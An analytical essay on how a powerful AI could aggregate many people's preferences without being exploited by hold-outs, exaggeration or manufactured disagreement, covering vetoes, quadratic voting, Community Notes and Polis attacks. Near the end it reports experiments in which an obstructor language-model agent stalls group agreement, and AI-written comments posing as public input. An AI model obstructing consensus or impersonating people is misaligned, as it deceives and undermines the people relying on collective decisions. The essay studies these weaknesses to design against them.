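Banning side payments would also keep a hold-out from collecting 990 units, but some people need compensation. Suppose 99 people gain 10 units each from a proposal and one person loses 50. If the others pay her 0.6 units each, she receives 59.4 and everyone gains. If the AI bans payments, her honest veto stops the proposal under unanimity, and she loses 50 under the two-thirds rule.

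In another experiment in the same survey, groups of three chose a policy, and some also had money to share. First proposals passed much more often in the groups with money, and their members were generally better off overall. A ban on money may also lead people to ask for favours or changes to the proposal itself, which are harder to detect.

A better rule would cap payments at the AI's estimate of each person's loss. In the worked case nobody loses anything, so a hold-out would get nothing. In the example above, the person who loses 50 units could receive up to 50. People would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses, but this is probably a smaller problem than letting each person charge whatever the others can afford.

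### Limiting the number of vetoes

A permanent veto can be worth much more than a veto over a single decision. In *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, Nunnari studies a group that repeatedly divides resources, with each division staying in force until the group agrees on another. A member with a permanent veto eventually gets almost everything, however patient the others are. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* finds an exception in a three-person model, where the two members without a veto can protect each other if they are patient and start with large enough shares.

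One remedy is to give everyone a limited number of vetoes. Suppose each of the 100 people has three to use over the next 1,000 decisions. Together they can block at most 300 proposals, and anyone who uses a veto to bargain over 10 units has one fewer to protect herself from a serious loss.

If the others give in to a hold-out's threat, she keeps her veto and can make the same threat next time. The AI should therefore deduct a veto as soon as she objects, even if she later changes her mind. But if she has three vetoes, her opponents could make three proposals that would hurt her, wait for her to block them all, and then make a fourth. To prevent this, the AI could limit how many proposals a group may make, or return a veto when it agrees that the proposal would have harmed her.

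Hervé Moulin's proportional veto limits people's power within a single decision with many options. A group with a given share of the voters can exclude up to about the same share of the options. In an example from *Policy Aggregation* (2024), 60% of the people can block an option if they all prefer the same 40% of the options to it. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists studies that apply the idea to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

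*Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) gives the exact rule. If there are n voters and m options, a group of k voters can exclude

⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At least one option always survives. With 100 people and 101 options, each person can exclude one, and ten people acting together can exclude ten. A hold-out can get rid of the option she likes least, but she can't impose the default on everyone else. According to Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Moulin showed that no rule can give groups more veto power than their share of the voters without sometimes excluding every option.

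With only two options, acting and not acting, the formula gives one veto to any group of 51 or more and none to smaller groups, which is simple majority rule. The proportional veto therefore protects minorities only if there are enough options, which gives people a reason to manipulate the list of options.

Suppose ten people rank a plan 50th out of 101 options. To block it, they would all have to prefer more than 90% of the options to it, and they prefer only 49. If they add 420 options that they all like better, they prefer 469 of the 521 options to the plan and can block it. The AI should therefore write the list itself or close it to additions before people know which plan is likely to win. Dong and colleagues also cover cases where the options form a continuous space and the rule measures them by volume instead of counting them. Near-copies would then add almost nothing, although someone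 would have to choose the scales for measuring volume.

The original rule also ignores whether people find an option acceptable. Dong and colleagues give an example in which nearly everyone accepts nearly all the options, but the only option to survive is one that nobody accepts. In their version, people rank the options and say which ones they accept, and nobody can help block an option she accepts. The AI may also find that no option is acceptable. An honest person who gains from a proposal presumably accepts it, so she could not help block it. But people could still lie about what they accept, and *Computing the proportional veto core* shows that, under the original rule, a voter who judges results by the worst option that might win can quickly work out a useful lie.

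Dong and colleagues prefer a version that makes it harder to block an option many people accept. This would weaken a hold-out who opposes a popular proposal, but also a minority that most people want to harm.

Even the original rule gives one person little protection from everyone else. If 2 of the 101 options would take everything she has, she can exclude only one of them.

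## Counting how strongly people agree

A rule that only counts people gives the same weight to someone who would lose everything and someone who would be slightly annoyed. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that picks whichever option beats every other in a majority vote would hurt them. A two-thirds threshold only raises the share of persecutors needed to 67%. If the AI also counts how strongly people feel, the victims' opposition can protect them. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 67 support the harm at strength 0.1 and 33 oppose it at strength 1. Support totals 6.7 and opposition totals 33, so the AI does nothing.

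### Yudkowsky's account of coherence

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises when more people actively agree, or when supporters have stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, and falls when more people actively disagree. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60%. If support must be at least twice opposition, as in the worked case, the 10% would block once each of them cared more than three times as much as each of the 60%.

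Muddle, spread and distance all weaken a wish. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that she would want a banana tomorrow. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now, ranging from wishes she would readily agree with to wishes she would find incomprehensible.

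Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about, and muddle, spread and distance weaken a call for action faster than they weaken a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

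### What caring more can achieve

Ten opponents can block 90 supporters of strength 1 by exaggerating their own strength to 5, or by actually coming to care five times as much. If only the number of people counted, the opponents would have to persuade 24 supporters to switch sides.

The same change can force an action. Suppose 30 people want something harmful and 70 oppose it. At strength 5, the 30 people's support counts as 30 × 5 = 150. That is more than twice the opposition of 70, so the AI does what the 30 want.

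If everyone else stays at strength 1, a group of k people out of 100 can block an action once each member's strength exceeds (100 − k)/(2k), and can force one once each member's strength reaches 2(100 − k)/k. Forcing therefore takes four times as much strength as blocking for a group of the same size. A lone objector needs a strength above 49.5 to block an action, and one person needs 198 to force an action on the other 99. A designer can prevent one person from doing either by capping how much strength the AI will count for each person.

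| Cap on strength | Smallest blocking group | Smallest forcing group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 67 |
| 2 | 21 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 29 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 |

Raising a headcount threshold makes it harder to force an action but easier to block one. Raising the cap on strength makes both easier. But a low cap limits the protection that counting strength was meant to provide. With a cap of 5, nine people cannot stop the other 91 from harming them, because the nine count for at most 45 and 91 is more than twice that.

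The figures in the table hold only if nobody responds. The 90 supporters could defeat the ten opponents by raising their own average strength from 1 to just over 1.1. If everyone went to strength 5, support would be 450 and opposition 50, and the AI would act as it would have originally, but everyone would be more rigid. However, each supporter can leave the effort to the others, and ten committed people are easier to organise than 90 contented ones.

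Entrenchment, if it survives extrapolation, works even on an AI that can read minds. But if the plan goes ahead anyway, someone who has taught herself to hate it is worse off than someone who only pretended to. That risk should discourage people from hardening their own views, but it won't discourage a leader who hardens his followers' views and leaves his own unchanged.

### Why doubters lose influence

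Muddle, spread and distance may all weaken the opinion of someone who sees merit on both sides or would revise her view after learning more, but they do little to weaken the opinion of someone who has never questioned hers and never would. If doubts halve the weight of each of the 90 supporters, support falls to 45, and the ten opponents can block at a strength just above 2.25 instead of 4.5.

It makes sense to discount muddle, because the AI can't satisfy someone who will complain whatever it does, but that reason doesn't apply to doubt. Splitting an unsure person between support and opposition, as a designer might do to be fair, would still give them little weight because the rule counts opposition double. Someone who is 70% likely to favour the proposal would count as 0.7 of a supporter and 0.3 of an opponent, adding only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 to the margin, while a certain supporter adds 1.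 A campaign that left all 90 supporters 30% unsure would produce 63 of support and 37 of opposition, which would block the proposal even though every supporter would still be more likely than not to favour it.

A better method counts only the difference between the two chances. Each doubtful supporter then counts as 0.4, so support totals 36 and opposition totals 10, and the AI acts. A dogmatic supporter still has 2.5 times the influence of a doubtful one.

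### Presenting an action as a prevention

If preventing something requires less support than bringing something about, people have a reason to describe what they want as a prevention. A group that wants the AI to convert everyone to its religion could ask it to prevent anyone from dying an unbeliever. Suppose bringing something about requires twice as much support as opposition, while preventing something requires only half as much support as opposition. The 30 people facing 70 opponents then need a total support of 140 for an action but only 35 for a prevention. They can reach 35 if their average strength of support is about 1.2.

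Yudkowsky's wording partly guards against this, because it requires little agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures and a lot to steer humanity into one. Preventing every future that contains an unbeliever leaves few futures, so it should count as steering. But somebody has to decide how to measure the slices, and a group can also seek bans one at a time. If there are 100 equal slices, 99 separate bans leave only one, and each ban may meet the lower requirement. To prevent this, the AI would have to consider each new ban together with the earlier ones when deciding how much agreement to require.

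Preventing a narrow range of outcomes can still do great harm. Banning the rites of one small community rules out few futures, but it may take away what that community values most, and the AI would have to act against people to enforce the ban. A designer could keep the lower agreement threshold only for objections to the AI's own proposed actions. But the AI would then need broad agreement before it could stop one person from hurting another.

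### Putting everyone on the same scale

One remedy for exaggeration is to rescale everyone's values before adding them up. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) rescale each person's utilities to range from 0 to 1, and show that only this method satisfies a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for group choice. Someone who multiplies all her utilities by five gains nothing, because the rescaling undoes the multiplication.

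However, if the AI rescales separately for each yes-or-no decision, everyone with a preference has strength 1, and the rule only counts how many people are on each side. The scale has to cover many decisions to keep any information about strength. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls scaling within one decision narrow and scaling across many decisions broad, and argues for broad scaling. Narrow scaling can favour A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. Broad scaling avoids this but requires a judgement about which options a person might ever face and how likely each one is.

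The paper looks for a scale that gives each person, or each moral theory, an equal say. It tentatively favours giving everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Cederborg describes what this would do for a man called Bob, who gives the highest possible value to one outcome and the lowest to all others.

Suppose there are N equally likely options. Bob values one at 1 and the rest at 0, so his standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1/√N. Scaling his values to give a standard deviation of 1 widens the gap between his favourite and the rest to about √N. Someone who values half the options at 1 and half at 0 has a standard deviation of ½, so her gap becomes 2. If 99 other people have values like hers and Bob's favourite is bad for all of them, they lose 198 in total. Bob outweighs them once √N is greater than 198, which takes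 a little over 39,000 options. To outweigh eight billion people, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, which is a small number compared with all the AIs or worlds that a powerful AI could create. The paper also considers scaling by the average distance from the median, which would let Bob outweigh the 99 with only 199 options.

Cederborg accepts that Bob would be a highly unusual mind. He also points out that the paper was mainly about one person weighing moral theories, with far fewer options to consider. But variance scaling rewards anyone who becomes more like Bob by coming to see every outcome but one as equally worthless.

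Setting everyone's range from 0 to 1 stops Bob, because his gap is then no larger than anyone else's. But suppose a woman's ordinary choices differ by up to 10 units, and she also dreads a remote outcome worth −1,000. Rescaling shrinks those ordinary differences to at most about 0.01, so an opponent could reduce her influence by getting something she dreads added to the list of options. She could also lie about options between her best and worst. If she values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, she can help A beat B by reporting that B is worth 0.

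### Giving everyone a budget

A limited budget of points makes people choose which decisions to influence most. Arbital compares CEV to Bostrom's parliament on this point. Suppose each of the 100 people gets ten points to spend across the next ten decisions. An opponent who spends five on one proposal has only five left for the other nine. If ten opponents do this, they still block the proposal, but they have less influence on the other nine.

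Someone who cares about only one of the ten decisions can put all ten points on it without losing anything. A budget therefore gives single-minded people an advantage, but the advantage is limited because nobody can exceed a strength of ten.

Longer budgets weaken that limit. If everyone gets 1,000 points for 1,000 decisions, one objector can spend 50 points to block a proposal that the other 99 people support at strength 1, and she can do this 20 times. Together, 100 people could block 2,000 proposals, twice as many as there are. Many short budgets are safer than one long one, but they stop a person from saving points for the decision that matters most to her.

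Opponents can also make proposals just to get her to spend her points, as they could with a limited supply of vetoes. And she may save her points if she expects others to defend something she values. So the number of points people spend doesn't reliably show how much they care.

### Making each extra vote cost more

In quadratic voting, each additional vote costs more than the last. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) explains that V votes cost V² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and five cost 25, with the fifth alone costing 9. Because the price of another vote rises roughly in proportion to the number a person already has, someone who cares twice as much should buy about twice as many. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports a proof by Lalley and Weyl that quadratic pricing is the only pricing rule that leads to efficient decisions whatever people's values are. The proof assumes that each voter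 takes the price of influence as given.

In the worked case, the ten opponents would each spend 25 credits for a strength of 5, and each supporter would spend 1. A lone objector would need 2,500 credits for 50 votes. If everyone had only 100 credits, nobody could cast more than ten votes, and the table above shows that blocking would take five people. Having to spend credits deters bluffing, but someone who has really come to care more will find the extra votes worth the credits. If the credits are money, a person with 100 times as much can cast ten times as many votes.

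A voter can get around the rising price of votes by splitting a purchase between identities. Someone who splits w credits evenly across n accounts gets √(nw) votes instead of √w. The lone objector could buy her 50 votes for 50 credits by using 50 accounts, or by making 49 copies of herself if each copy counted as a separate voter.

Two real people can gain in a similar way. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers voters who each put half their credits towards the other's favourite project. With 100 credits each, they would get each project about 14 votes instead of 10. The paper notes that each voter has a reason to break the deal unless they expect to work together again, and suggests changing the voters often. An AI that consults the same population for decades can't change its voters, so such deals could last.

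*Toward Web 4.0* cites numerical examples by Tamai and Kasahara in which quadratic voting is more vulnerable to bribery than voting at a constant price, because a briber can exploit how cheap each person's first few votes are. The review also describes cases where everyone wants the same result but some people know more about whether a proposal is good. In those cases, rising prices can lead the better-informed people to abstain, and a constant price works better. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) adds that votes should stay secret until the end, so that nobody can decide what to spend after seeing earlier results.

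### Lying about utilities in a bargain

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied what happens when two people can lie about how much they value a good they are dividing. The good is divided by the Nash formula, which maximises the product of their gains. Both want as much as possible, so they can lie only about how quickly extra amounts lose value for them. The formula gives less to a person whose gains lose value quickly, so each does best, whatever the other says, by claiming that every extra unit is worth as much as the last. When both make this claim, they get equal shares.

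Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, gives an example in which one person values a share x at √x and the other values it at x. If both are honest, the formula maximises √x · (1 − x), and the first person gets a third. If she lies, she gets half. The second person is already making the best claim he can.

Equal division depends on limiting what people may claim. Gómez also lets them claim that each extra unit is worth more than the last, and uses a coin toss to decide who gets everything if their claims are incompatible. The first person could then end up with anything from a quarter to a half, and whoever can commit to a claim first has the advantage. Someone who has really changed her values before an AI counts them has made such a commitment.

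Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considers several goods, so that people can also lie about which ones they prefer. He proves that, under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, two people who both lie can end up with a division that honest people would reach by trading from equal incomes. This outcome is stable, meaning that neither person can do better by changing only her own lie. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, finds the same for any number of people when the rule adds up their utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1.

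These results suggest that lies can sometimes cancel out and leave a fair division. But there may be other stable outcomes, and the theorems are about people dividing goods for their own use, not people who want to hurt one another. An AI's decision is also more like a public good, because it affects everyone. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends Sobel's result to public goods if everyone prefers having some of each good to going without any one of them. Without that assumption, even two people can end up with an outcome where one could be made better off without making the other worse off.

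### Ignoring strength and setting a floor

The surest way to stop people from exaggerating is to ask them only which side they are on. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that has to choose between two responses in each of many situations. Each person votes for one response in each situation, and an extra vote never makes a response less likely. Nobody in this model can gain by misreporting, even if the AI sometimes chooses at random.

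The drawback appears when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under random dictatorship, one of these rules, there is no limit to how far total welfare can fall below the best possible. When they tested the rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, they found only a limited loss. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed over how much things mattered. But these data come from ordinary surveys, and a rule for a powerful AI must also work when some people are fanatics.

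One alternative is to maximise total welfare while keeping each person above a floor, such as the welfare they would get if the AI chose at random. The AI does this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. In a test on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, nobody fell below the chosen level. Most of the loss in total welfare came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

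Plain exaggeration doesn't affect a floor set at zero, because multiplying someone's utilities by five can't turn a loss into a gain. But exaggeration can still distort the total the AI maximises above the floor. A person could also misstate what she cares about, or develop tastes that require everyone else to give up more to meet her floor. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) considers complete protection against misreporting too restrictive for AI systems that learn from preferences, and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

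### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Yudkowsky makes his coherence rules optional because they could be hard to remove. If changing the AI's procedure requires a compromise, people can hardly ever get rid of the requirement to compromise. He reclassifies the rules as "auxiliary dynamics" and would include them in the starting design only if they didn't make it too hard to agree on better ones. He also thinks such additions are guesses, make the AI harder to build, and are easier to add later than to remove.

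The AI would still need some measure of agreement for the first rewrite, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how far support should have to outweigh opposition. Suppose support has to be ten times the opposition, with each person's view weighted by how strongly they hold it. Without a cap on the weights, 30 people out of 100 could rewrite the rules against the wishes of the other 70 if they cared about 23 times as much. If no one's view could count for more than five times anyone else's, it would take at least 67 people to force a rewrite, but any two who cared five times as much as the rest could block one.

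## Telling real disagreement from manufactured disagreement

Caps, budgets and rising prices limit what a person can gain by exaggerating an objection, but they don't show whether the objection is sincere. Manufactured disagreement is opposition that people feign, inflate or produce in others to stop an action or gain a concession. A few existing systems ask people directly what they think and act only on what opposing groups accept. Researchers have studied attacks on one of these systems, Community Notes, in some detail.

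### How Community Notes scores a note

The social network X uses a system called Community Notes to attach corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same algorithm. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes about one note in ten.

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*, the algorithm assumes that each rating is roughly

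μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average across all ratings, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. The algorithm estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the ratings. It infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, assigning similar ones to people who keep liking the same notes and opposite ones to people who keep disagreeing.

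Once the algorithm has assigned each rater a viewpoint, scoring a note amounts to fitting a line to its ratings. The horizontal axis is the rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis is the rating minus μ and the rater's usual leniency. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's score. X publishes the note if the score is at least 0.40, the slope is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

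Suppose there are 100 raters, each with a viewpoint of −0.5 or 0.5. Since μ and the typical rater's leniency are each about 0.17, "helpful" counts as 0.66 and "not helpful" as −0.34. The table leaves out an adjustment for notes with few ratings.

| Who finds the note helpful | Score | Size of slope | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0 | yes |
| All 50 on one side, none of 50 on the other | 0.16 | 1 | no |
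| All 90 on one side, none of 10 on the other | 0.16 | 1 | no |
| All 90 on one side, 5 of 10 on the other | 0.41 | 0.5 | no |
| All 90 on one side, 6 of 10 on the other | 0.46 | 0.4 | yes |

Ninety supporters facing ten opponents do no better than 50 facing 50, because the line runs through each side's average, however many people that side has. The note needs a majority of the smaller side, so five of the ten opponents can block it, compared with 34 people under the two-thirds rule.

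The adjustment for few ratings pulls each note's score towards zero, as if the note had about nine extra ratings that gave it no credit. A note that every rater calls helpful needs about 14 ratings under Laprevotte's formula.

Raters can also hurt their own side by rating honestly. A "somewhat helpful" rating from a typical rater counts as 0.16, so it can pull a note just above the 0.40 threshold below it. Selvam and colleagues show that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If the existing raters are clustered at −0.5 and like the note, one hostile rating from someone at −1 tilts the fitted line so steeply that its value at zero rises. Honesty is guaranteed to be safe in a plain vote between two fixed options, but not here.

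### Feigning a divide

Because the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, an attacker can choose a viewpoint for each account he controls. He has some accounts rate old notes as one side would and others as the other side would. When they all rate his note as helpful, it appears to have support from both sides.

Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X simulated this attack using X's public data and code. They trained a small model to predict a note's score and viewpoint from its text, and used those predictions to choose each account's ratings. After 100 ratings each, the 100 simulated accounts were spread across viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4.

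Fewer than ten added ratings from accounts in that range could lift 7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. With ratings from accounts at more extreme viewpoints, the share was 10.7%. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was between 27% and 32%. Added ratings could not lift any of the notes that raters had clearly rejected. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all for phone numbers to verify the accounts.

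These figures are for the core algorithm alone, and X has other defences. One is a check for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way, which makes it risky to reuse accounts. The team also added a step in which X asks some contributors to rate particular notes and recomputes the score from those ratings alone. If the new score is much lower than the original, X doesn't publish the note. An attacker whose accounts each had a 1% chance of being asked would need 100 times as many, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. That may deter someone who wants to promote a note, but it is trivial for anyone trying to influence a powerful AI.

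An AI that required agreement across groups would have the same weakness if people could choose their group by how they answered earlier questions. Assigning people to groups by something harder to fake, such as place of birth, would prevent this, but the designer would then have to decide which divisions matter.

### Withholding agreement

Suppressing a note is easier, since raters only need to call it unhelpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters were honest, while others rated notes down because the notes were helpful.

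When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes. X's algorithm filters out raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. This removed most of the hostile raters while they were few, but at about 12% they changed the outcomes themselves, so their ratings matched often enough to pass the filter.

Hostile raters who targeted only one side's notes needed to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note on that side, and they left the other side's notes almost untouched. If honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their own politics, a hostile share as small as 5% could be enough.

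The simulation probably overstates the danger, because its hostile raters can tell which notes are helpful enough to publish and always rate them down. The algorithm also performed poorly without hostile raters, failing to publish at least 30% of helpful notes. But the filter's failure is still a serious warning for any AI that judges people's reliability by how often they agree with its decisions, because obstructors who can change those decisions will look reliable.

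Laprevotte proposes a rule that prevents a lone obstructor from undoing a decision to publish a note. The rule compares a new note with notes that X has already published, using eight measures of how much support and opposition each received from each side. It publishes the new note if that note does at least as well on every measure as several earlier ones, and would still do so after one more opposing rating of the greatest possible weight. When Laprevotte applied the rule to 857,256 past notes, it selected 75% of those that X had published and about 36,000 others. A random sample of raters found these additions about as helpful as the notes that only X had published.

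A designer could require a margin of ten opposing ratings instead of one, but good notes would then take longer to be published. Manipulation also has lasting effects under the rule, because if an attacker gets several weak notes published, they become precedents that make similar notes easier to publish.

### Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

Polis is a website for large public discussions. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into opinion groups. For each statement, it then estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplies these chances. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree, the statement scores 0.72. A group of 10 has as much influence on the score as a group of 90.

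Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used Polis in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project to let the public write rules for a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who cast 38,252 votes and fell into two opinion groups. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles, which put the cut-off score at about 0.72. The model they trained on the resulting list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

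Multiplying across groups protects minorities, but it also gives people a reason to form new groups. Suppose 100 people are split into two groups of 50, and five people in each group oppose a statement. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which passes. If those ten opponents vote the same way on enough other statements, Polis may put them in a group of their own. The other two groups then agree unanimously, but the score falls to about zero.

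The number of groups affects the score even if opposition is spread evenly among them. If 90% of every group agrees, the score is 0.73 with three groups and 0.66 with four, so a campaign that splits people into more groups can get a statement rejected without changing anyone's mind about it. If the system takes a fixed number of principles, people can also push out one they dislike by submitting many bland ones that everyone accepts.

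Huang and colleagues had some protection against manipulation because they chose the participants, made them vote on 30 statements before writing their own, and removed duplicates and nonsense. They also deleted statements they considered irrelevant, such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity. Moderators with this power can manipulate the result themselves. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, write that the system discourages trolling. But trolls want attention, and someone trying to change the result would behave differently. Nobody seems to have tested Polis against a coordinated attack like the ones on Community Notes.

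### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for a statement that people with different views can all endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to elect a winner, which it shows to the group. The members then write criticisms, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

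The study involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people give their sincere opinions. They call for attempts to break it and for research into what a strategic participant would do. In their results, the system's first statements weighted minority and majority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minorities more than their share. A likely tactic, then, is for someone who agrees with the majority to criticise the draft from a more extreme position than their own, which could gain them influence.

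The system uses rankings partly to stop people from exaggerating how strongly they feel. Experiments with an earlier version tested several ways of combining opinions, including one based only on the most dissatisfied participant's opinion, which would reward whoever complained most convincingly.

### What people hide before a unanimous vote

The Habermas Machine's participants never talk to one another, unlike people in most groups that need agreement. Discussion might bring real objections into the open.

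Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Each participant received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. When the verdict had to be unanimous and there was no discussion, over a third of those whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict in groups of three, and nearly half did in groups of six. The predicted rates were 31% and 65%. But when a group held a non-binding straw poll first, most people revealed their clues honestly, and the final votes largely followed the poll.

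Those participants all wanted a correct verdict. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), Austen-Smith and Feddersen study committees whose members may want different things. They prove that a unanimity rule can support fully honest discussion only if everyone knows that all members share preferences. Majority rule can sometimes support it without that condition.

Requiring unanimity encourages lying because a liar can still veto the plan. Suppose three people have to decide on an AI's plan, and each has private evidence that it is safe or that it is risky. Ann has seen evidence of risk, but she would still accept the plan if at least one of the others had seen evidence of safety. The other two may have the same standard, or they may want two of the three to have seen evidence of safety. Ann considers claiming that she saw evidence of safety.

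| The other two | Their evidence | Effect of Ann's lie if two votes are enough | Effect under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | one safe, one risky | the plan passes, as she wants | the plan passes, as she wants |
| Eager | both risky | the plan passes against her wishes | she vetoes the plan |

In every other case the lie changes nothing. If two votes are enough, lying might backfire, so Ann may prefer to be honest, but under unanimity lying can only help her. A rule that seems to protect dissent therefore gives people who favour a plan a reason to hide their doubts about it.

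Social pressure can hide dissent too, since a lone objector who speaks openly faces opposition from everyone else. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) models people whose stated preferences shift towards those of the people around them. It proves that a rule can reach the same consensus under every pattern of influence only if everyone already privately prefers the same option. Secret ballots remove much of the pressure, but they make it harder to ask objectors for their reasons.

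### Groups of AI agents

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents can reach agreement when one of them obstructs it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a stake in which number the group chose. They could talk for up to 50 rounds, and the game ended early if two thirds of them voted to stop. A group succeeded if all its honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

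Even with no obstructor, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Adding one obstructor to a group of eight honest agents made the success rate collapse. The obstructor mostly kept the others talking until time ran out, and rarely led them to a wrong answer.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small models far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their success rates are little evidence of what stronger agents could do. The difference between conditions is more informative. Telling the agents that an obstructor might be present, when none was, cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Someone who wants to prevent agreement may therefore only need to spread a rumour that others are acting in bad faith.

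*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents failed to agree even when obstructors made up less than a third of the group, a level at which a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to succeed. Adding a filter that made each agent ignore extreme values restored agreement. Such a filter is sensible when nobody cares which number the group settles on, but when people disagree about values, the extreme positions may belong to the sincere people with the most to lose.

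Other methods give more weight to agents that report high confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that this relies on hostile agents to report their confidence honestly, and instead has the receiving agents judge the sender's confidence.

### AI-written participants

People can also use AI to pose as members of the public. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss sent 1,001 computer-written comments to a US government consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. These made up more than half of the comments received. When Weiss asked people to tell the computer-written comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. The language model he used is primitive by current standards.

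A whole conversation gives a reader more evidence than a single comment, but it can still deceive people. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell human online discussions from AI-generated ones, and warns that AI discussions could go undetected among real ones. Accuracy was highest for threads of about eight comments and fell for longer ones. People who spotted the AI often pointed to excessive politeness and agreement. But an attacker could easily tell a model to be rude, and a reviewer who relied on these signs would exclude polite people.

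X handles the problem by letting only people rate notes, though it has allowed AI systems to write them since July 2025. An AI that waits for agreement could likewise accept proposals and arguments from anyone but check the identity of those who vote.

### Asking for reasons

A reviewer who can't tell who is sincere can still ask whether an objection has substance. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, works this way. It has no formal membership, which makes strict voting impossible, as Crocker (2013) noted in a review of its draft guidance. Instead, it looks for what it calls rough consensus.

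*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. If a hundred people are in favour and five are against, the group might not have rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered. It might have rough consensus with only five in favour, if the hundred against are repeating an objection that the group has already dealt with. The chair decides whether there is rough consensus, and can go ahead while someone is still objecting.

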